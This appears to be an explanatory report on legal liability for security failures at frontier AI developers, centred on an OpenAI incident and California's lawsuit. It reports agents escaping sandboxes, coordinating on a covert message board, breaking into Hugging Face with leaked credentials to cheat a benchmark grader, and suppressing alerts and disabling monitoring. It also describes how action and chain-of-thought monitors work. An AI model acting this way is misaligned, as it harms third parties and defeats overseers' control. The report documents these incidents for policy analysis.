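# Penalising security failures at developers of AI systems that speed up AI research

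## Systems that speed up AI research and the security standards their developers publish

A research-accelerating system is an AI system that does or speeds up a substantial part of the work of building new AI systems. The ones in use in 2026 are general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, that write code and run experiments inside the companies that trained them. These companies are frontier developers, which train the most computation-intensive AI models. The leading frontier developers each publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including how it secures its models. Much of that security protects the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

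A security shortfall occurs when a developer's security is weaker than the developer has stated or than the law requires. Governments in the United States and the European Union are still working out how to respond to these shortfalls. Developers' security frameworks began as voluntary documents. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, they later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A company's promise about security can therefore now have legal consequences that it lacked when the company first made it.

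### How much AI research AI now does

Some of the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. In September 2026, the company began reporting how much of its own research and development AI performs, in a post titled *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale from the non-profit Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, at which an AI system finds a problem and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

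In August 2026, 26 per cent of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement by comparing its choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

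The share of work that AI leads is a separate measure from the speed of the research. Anthropic estimated in its Risk Report of August 2026 that its research was significantly faster with AI than without, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Outsiders can check such estimates only in part. The non-profit evaluator METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen it.

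Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported smaller effects in October 2026, in the safety report for its model Gemini 4 Argon. The Russian technology site iXBT summarised the report in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code. Agents handled 11.9 per cent of pull requests (proposed code changes) from start to finish in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April, and about 88 per cent of changes still needed a human's corrections. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April, about 30 per cent faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind concluded, partly from a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, that AI had not significantly accelerated its research process as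 a whole.

At about the same time, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, in which models help build their successors. His remark is hard to reconcile with the safety report. The difference matters because Google recommends stronger security for a model once its use has substantially accelerated AI progress.

### Why security matters more for these systems

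Someone who steals an AI system that speeds up AI research gets help in building the next system as well as the system itself. Google gives this reason for stronger security in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which says that unrestricted access to such a model could speed a hostile group's progress towards more powerful models and other dangerous capabilities, with effects on society's ability to govern AI that may last. For a model that can fully automate AI research, Google expects that anyone with enough computing power could go far beyond today's dangerous capabilities in a short time. In Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, and a single theft could erase a lead of that size.

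Google makes a counterargument in the same document. It expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows rather than from a model alone. If so, stolen weights are worth less without the surrounding tools, data and expertise, and very costly security is harder to justify. How much less they are worth is uncertain. Anthropic seems to treat its methods as worth stealing too. Mathur reports that it has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments, to protect its algorithmic secrets along with the weights.

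The other reason is that developers use these systems heavily before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. By August 2026 Anthropic had two unreleased successors to its model Claude Mythos 5, and its researchers were using the stronger one to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work on the company's main internal platform at any one time that month. A monitor screened each action before it went ahead and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 out of more than a billion in a month. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Mint reports that about 50 of those reach a human.

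A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model therefore misses the months in which the model does most to speed up research. Developers have begun to treat internal use as a stage with its own risks. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company will also experiment with a two-week wait before using a new frontier model to train later ones.

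### Four kinds of security shortfall

Most security standards focus on **theft of weights by outsiders**. The attacker may be a lone criminal or a state intelligence service, and a defence that stops one may do little against the other. A shortfall exists as soon as protection drops below the stated or required level, even if nobody has taken anything. But not every flaw is a shortfall. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Mathur reports Amodei's view that AI-driven searches are finding flaws on this scale across the industry. If that is right, the presence of flaws alone cannot distinguish a negligent developer from a careful one, and a regulator needs some standard to measure them against.

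**Misuse by insiders** involves employees or contractors who already have access. They might copy the weights, alter a model, or use internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product. Whether such misuse counts as a shortfall can depend on how the developer words its own standard. According to Anthropic's public history of its framework (2026), the company's main security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders since May 2025. A theft by such an insider would be a grave failure, but it arguably wouldn't breach that standard.

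**Containment failure** occurs when a model being tested or used internally reaches systems that its developer meant to keep it out of. Nobody steals the model, and the victim may be a third party. According to Johnson, it emerged in the summer of 2026 that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped their testing environments, in some cases hacking into real systems while pursuing an objective. In the best-known case, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed in June that three of its own models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. It later raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", SC Media reports.

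A developer can make a **false statement about security** even if its security is good and nobody has suffered a loss. A developer with poor security has not made one if it has claimed nothing. The statement's precision matters most, because a court can test a claim that two people must approve every access to the weights far more easily than a claim that security is strong.

One event can fall under several of these headings. If an employee who is a spy steals the weights of a model whose developer had advertised strict access controls, the event involves a theft, a misuse of access and quite possibly a false statement by the developer, and each requires different proof.

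### RAND's security levels

The usual yardstick for the protection of weights comes from RAND, an American research institute, which published five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers who attack opportunistically, with modest effort.
- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
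- Level 4: the standard operations of the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, which in practice means capable states.
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

RAND also listed concrete measures for each level, but developers who cite the levels do not necessarily adopt the measures. Google says in a footnote to its framework that it refers to RAND's goals and principles, not the measures, and quotes RAND's caution that the benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Used this way, "level 3" is a claim about which attackers would fail. Short of an actual attack, outsiders can test it only by simulating one or by judging the defences as a whole.

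The scale is also poorly suited to containment failure. RAND designed it around people trying to obtain the weights, whereas in a containment failure the model gets out of the developer's control. Google acknowledges that the RAND framework was not designed specifically for the risks of systems that speed up AI research, but uses it as the most useful reference available.

### What the developers promise

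A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger security or other safeguards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research, and each judges for itself whether a model has reached one.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, covers Google DeepMind's models and has two such thresholds. A model reaches the lower one when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and Google then recommends security level 3. A model reaches the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google then recommends level 4 and stresses that the whole field must adopt it. It recommends only "level 2+" for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks. Level 3 "may include"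 measures to prevent anyone from gaining access alone, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. Level 4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security.

Google's framework allows it to depart from these recommendations. Google can continue developing and deploying a model past either threshold if the recommended security is in place, or if it otherwise judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Giving a model level 2 protection when the framework recommends level 3 would therefore not necessarily violate the framework. If every competitor had weak security, Google could use that to justify having weak security too.

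Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July, sets a more elaborate threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Progress must be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, so that one year brings what two years would have brought. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would bring a gain of about 81-fold (nine times nine) in a year, since the improvements multiply.

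This definition excludes the case where AI tools make research far faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress run out and the overall pace stays flat. Anthropic stated in July that it would not count the threshold as crossed in that case, because the threshold is meant to mark the onset of runaway self-improvement. But a stolen model would be just as useful to the thief, so the threshold is a poor guide to how much harm a theft could do.

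Anthropic recommends to the industry that a developer past the threshold make a strong argument that theft of its weights would not help anyone, including top-tier states, to cause catastrophic harm. That would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", though SL4 does not quite match this target because RAND places the most determined operations of top-tier states at level 5. The recommendation also covers malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and publish reports on the results, with outside review.

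Two of the policy's commitments are easier for a regulator to check. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. It also commits to following the descriptions of safeguards in its regular Risk Reports, or reporting noteworthy deviations. But the most concrete account of ASL-3 security, which Anthropic published in October 2024, is labelled non-binding. The measures it lists include hardware authentication devices, fake model weights as decoys, and approval by several people before anyone can access the real weights.

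Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, sets two capability levels for each kind of risk. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research, or when it delivers a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. High capability triggers security controls, while Critical capability requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards.

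That gap became a practical problem in August 2026, though in cybersecurity rather than AI research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI tightened sandboxing (the isolation of a running model from other systems), network access and permissions across its research systems, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also announced it was rewriting the framework. These steps were substantial, but OpenAI chose them after the event, and no outsider could have said beforehand whether it was obliged to take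 them.

OpenAI (2026) presents a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, as an explanation of how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice, while the Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. The risk tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* cover cyber offence, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but AI self-improvement has no tier of its own. Anthropic also keeps separate compliance documents for laws such as SB 53. A regulator who finds that a developer has broken a promise about a system that speeds up AI research may therefore first have to establish which document contained the promise.

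All three companies define their thresholds more precisely than the security measures that go with them. Anthropic and OpenAI specify numerically how much AI research must speed up to reach the threshold, but none of the three sets out a fixed list of controls for that point that an inspector could check.

### Legal terms and the main views

A regulator is a public body or official with the power to enforce a set of rules. In the United States, this includes state attorneys general as well as federal agencies. Liability is legal responsibility for breaking a rule or causing harm, which a court or regulator can enforce. A civil penalty is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Unlike a civil penalty, it can require a developer to repair its security.

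The main disagreement is over which rules or commitments developers should be liable for breaking. Some think general law is enough, because states can enforce the rules that already bind every business, as California is doing in its case against OpenAI, and federal agencies can pursue false statements about security made to consumers, investors or government buyers. Others would hold each developer to its own published framework. A third group distrusts companies' own standards and wants the law to set the standard and independent outsiders to check whether developers meet it. Anthropic has moved some way towards this position by writing in its policy that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

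Some see the theft of weights mainly as a national security matter and would give the federal government control through export rules and testing before release. Some versions of this approach include preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state law. Others would keep penalties small whatever the standard, because they expect a developer that faces large fines for broken promises to make fewer promises.

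## General state law: the Hugging Face intrusion and California's case against OpenAI

Every American state bans deceptive business practices, and state officials can generally sue over a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the community at large. Well before the incidents of 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told companies that "existing California laws apply to both the development and use of AI", in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Legal Advisories on the Application of California Law* (January 2025). When he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, he said in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that the law is the same for a car or a toy: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

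The word "test" matters because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The laws Bonta relies on apply to a business both before and after it releases a product.

Fifteen other attorneys general expressed a similar view in a joint letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. All 15 are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so the view has support in both parties.

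### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

OpenAI gave the fullest account of the intrusion in a technical report on 26 August, and a shorter one in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was testing several models, chiefly an internal research prototype it calls IM1, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must find and exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the classifiers that normally stop them from hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct route to the internet, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, which had internet access.

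The trouble had started two months earlier, in training runs for new research models:

- **12 May.** An agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the notes and added their own, and the service turned into a message board.
- **26 May.** Agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
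- **26–27 June.** Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **4–7 July.** The agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
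- **8–9 July.** Agents rebuilt the message board in a new form and got back onto the internet.
- **10 July.** An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them on the board.
- **11–13 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.
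- **19–21 July.** An alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, according to the passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer by then, because it was easy to work out from the published code. But they had also read that the official grader checks how an agent found its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the grader did not make.

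Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Some read the board, described what was happening as unethical and refused to join the attack.

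### The missing safeguards, and who noticed

OpenAI's released products come with system prompts, safety classifiers and an automatic reviewer that checks an agent's actions. None of these were in use during the test. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the system prompt and software setup of its production ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

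The test also lacked chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a separate system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents' reasoning contained many signs that a monitor could have detected. For example, one agent carried on after writing that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized".

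This omission is harder to defend than the missing classifiers. A classifier that blocks hacking would have spoiled a test of hacking ability, but a monitor can read an agent's reasoning and alert staff without affecting the result.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when its AI-assisted detection flagged the compromise. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system of unknown origin. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no tampering with the public models and datasets its users download. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

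OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's investigation began with the alert of 19 July. When its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again, Hugging Face replied that its own inquiry had turned up OpenAI's server name.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to the company's own alert about unusual activity on its network, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. On either account, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening.

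### Other containment failures in 2026

OpenAI had a second containment failure in July that bears more directly on AI research. A pre-release model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The contest's own instructions are to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in the newsletter thezvi. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the model got out of its sandbox and posted there, and that OpenAI paused it. The harm was trivial compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but the model was doing AI research and published a research result.

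Anthropic has had comparable failures, including the cyberattacks by three of its models that it disclosed in June. KQED also describes an April test in which a researcher challenged an early version of Claude Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then built a way to reach the wider internet, which it had not been asked to do. KPBS reports that Meta has also found its systems hacking into places they should not have been.

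The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and a second company did not notice at first when their models tried to break out. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University, told the newspaper that the companies were moving too fast to do things well.

It is unclear whether the models behind the Hugging Face attack count as systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI describes IM1 as about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and used by a small number of staff for internal research. Its August post gives no rating for the model's ability to do AI research. Press accounts of the Anthropic incidents are also about escape and hacking rather than research ability. Under general state law, an attorney general can sue over unsafe testing or a false statement whatever capability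 threshold the model has reached, without having to prove that the developer misjudged its own thresholds.

### What California alleges

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The state has since accused OpenAI of withholding detailed answers. It filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 defendants whom it may name later.

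The complaint contains two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and the other for public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that in the first, California accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and of allowing its agents to enter other people's systems without authorisation. In the second, California argues that unsafe development, training and testing endanger the public.

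The state attributes several assurances to OpenAI and sets facts against them:

| Assurance that California attributes to OpenAI | What California sets against it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI runs its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. |
| It monitors its models robustly. | It learned of the attack days late. In October it reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. |
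| Its sandboxes are strong enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage. | Hundreds of agents broke out, and OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. |
| It applies appropriate safeguards throughout development. | It omits or removes protections while training and experimenting, and it failed to follow its own internal policies. |

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the October admission. The state also lists attacks on other victims, including code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. International Business Times UK reports that the complaint describes access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The figure of 80 covers losses of control that OpenAI itself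 reported, not all of which were attacks on outsiders.

California's evidence for the right-hand side of the table is strong because much of it comes from OpenAI. Its evidence for the assurances on the left-hand side is weaker. The state paraphrases them in the introduction to its complaint, but a court will want the exact words, their date and their audience. If OpenAI told customers that it watched these tests constantly, its admission that the monitors were not running comes close to proving that assurance false. A promise of "robust" monitoring is much harder to disprove, since OpenAI did monitor much of its other work.

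The allegation about internal policies may overlap with a dispute that began in July. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have entered a risk category for which OpenAI's policies required a pause in development. Under general law, breaking an internal policy isn't an offence in itself. A breach would help California mainly as evidence that a public statement about the policy was false, or that OpenAI understood the danger.

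In a later newsletter, Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "failed to keep its models secure", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Nobody had stolen a model, so Bonta's use of "secure" includes containing a model as well as protecting it from theft. RAND's security levels don't cover containment.

California brought neither claim under SB 53, its frontier AI law, and the complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provisions of the Civil Code. KQED's reporting suggests this is because SB 53 requires developers to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it base a claim on violations of other laws.

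### What the state has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, section 17200) bans "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. Each word is a separate ground, and the state needs only one. HackerNoon's *GitHub Committed Unlawful Business Practices* (2023) reprints a pleading in which plaintiffs in an unrelated case recited the usual tests.

A practice is **unlawful** if it breaks some other law, and the obvious candidates here are laws against computer intrusion. An expert at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state that had done the same thing deliberately would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that statute punishes intentional access, and California's own computer crime law requires a person to act knowingly. OpenAI didn't know that its agents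 were inside Hugging Face. The state would have to persuade a court that the company's earlier warnings amount to knowledge, or that what an agent writes in its reasoning counts as the knowledge of the company running it. Accepting the second argument would be a large step for a court.

A practice is **unfair** if it is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or injurious to consumers. California courts have also asked whether the practice's harm outweighs its usefulness. This ground fits careless testing best because it doesn't depend on a false statement or another statute. It is also the vaguest, so a developer has little idea in advance how much security is enough.

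A practice is **fraudulent** if it is likely to deceive consumers. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, or that a customer lost money, though a private plaintiff would have to show a loss. Of the three grounds, this one covers the most of the security shortfalls described earlier, because the state could sue over a false claim about access to model weights before any theft took place.

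A **public nuisance** must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. California argues that a future loss of control could put at risk any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection, and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The state has some precedent for applying nuisance law to a company's products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was dangerous. Evidence of that knowledge was crucial. To show that OpenAI knew of the danger, California would rely on the events of May and June and on OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the state says go back nearly ten years.

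### What the state could win

California is asking for injunctions, civil penalties, the surrender of profits, and the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained through unfair competition. An injunction would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement, the total could be far larger, so the amount depends mainly on how the court counts violations. Recovering profits may be difficult because OpenAI never sold the model that led the attack, and the state would have to show what the company gained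 by testing it carelessly.

The injunction is therefore the most important remedy. OpenAI has already adopted rules that a court could turn into legal duties. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After one of the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An inspector could use records to check compliance with both rules, but they are company policy, so OpenAI can change them at any time.

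### OpenAI's reply and its possible defences

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

The factual part of this reply is accurate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents at the major developers in which agents defied what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But the reply is a poor legal defence, because a state can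 sue one company at a time, and if every laboratory knew that agents tend to escape, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

OpenAI has a better argument about **foreseeability**. It says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got out by chaining together previously unknown flaws. A company can hardly patch a flaw that the software's maker hasn't discovered. OpenAI had also repaired Artifactory days before the attack.

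OpenAI's own timeline counts against it. The company needed to foresee only that agents might use Artifactory to reach the internet, not the particular flaw, and by 26 May agents had already done so. An internal team had seen forbidden internet access, yet the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp the significance of the message board. That gap in understanding might help an individual manager, but a company can't easily excuse itself by showing that its teams failed to share information. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post, published the same day, says they "should have".

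OpenAI could also base a defence on **SB 53**. It could argue that California's legislature decided which dangerous AI incidents developers must report and left this kind out, so Bonta is using a general law to impose duties that lawmakers declined to create. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has permitted, but it distinguished permitting conduct from merely failing to prohibit it. SB 53 doesn't permit intrusions like the one at Hugging Face. The argument would be stronger against a complaint that OpenAI had failed to disclose its other incidents.

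OpenAI can attack the **nuisance claim** by arguing that the known harm fell on a few organisations. Hugging Face found limited damage, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI can argue that the dispute is therefore between it and the companies its agents attacked, which can sue for their own losses. California's answer depends on the other incidents and the risk of worse ones, which is partly why the details of the 80 losses of control matter. OpenAI can also argue that tests of hacking ability have social value, since a developer that doesn't run them can't tell how dangerous its model is. But California objects to unsafe testing, and OpenAI's own findings about monitoring suggest that it could have run the same test more safely.

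The deception and unfairness grounds look stronger than the nuisance claim. The deception ground could still fail if OpenAI's statements were vague or concerned other systems. No court had ruled on either claim when International Business Times UK reported on the filing in mid-November.

### Other states, the 2025 agreement and private suits

The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August have achieved less so far. They demanded that the company preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions and of staff concerns about safeguards, and that it protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. The letter is not a court order, and OpenAI had disabled ExploitGym two weeks before it.

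The letter also shows the risk of acting on early reports. Its signatories wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the test environment was isolated, but OpenAI later said it had tested and validated the sandbox. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement that his state had joined, described the experimental model as "released", although OpenAI had not released it. Both points would matter to a court, because a company's duties during a test may differ from its duties to customers.

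Other states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under similar laws. Florida sued in June for deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, among other claims, and sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). That is four times California's rate. By November, at least eight states were suing over the chatbot's alleged harm to users, the Associated Press reports. Those cases concern a released product with identifiable users, so a win for the states would not settle whether the same laws apply to a test inside a laboratory.

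California also has leverage over OpenAI that other states lack. Bonta was among the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company in 2025, under a binding agreement that contains security commitments. One commitment requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting. OpenAI said in its notice of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the incident.

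An agreement like this could be easier to enforce than a public statement, because the state would have to show only that OpenAI broke a promise to the attorney general and would not have to prove what consumers believed. Much would depend on the agreement's wording, particularly whether "each model" includes a research prototype that the company never planned to release. Neither of the two claims in the November suit is for breach of the agreement.

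Advocacy groups warning of catastrophic risks have sued large AI companies to freeze their models, according to a report linked in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. No state has asked for as much. Private plaintiffs who sue under the California laws that Bonta is using face obstacles that he does not. They must have lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and must have suffered a special injury, different from the general public's, to sue over a public nuisance. Hugging Face could probably meet both conditions, but a group worried about a future catastrophe would struggle to meet either.

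## Federal law on false security statements to consumers, investors and government buyers

Three federal bodies can act against a developer that overstates its security, even without a statute about AI. Which of them has a case depends mainly on whom the developer misled. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, and the Justice Department recovers money from suppliers that cheat the government.

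Suppose a developer states on its website that two people must approve every access to the weights of its best model, which does much of the developer's AI research. In fact, 40 engineers can each copy the weights alone, and the security team has told senior managers so. Nobody has stolen anything. The developer sells a chatbot to the public, has shares on the stock market and supplies a federal agency.

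### The FTC and consumers

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

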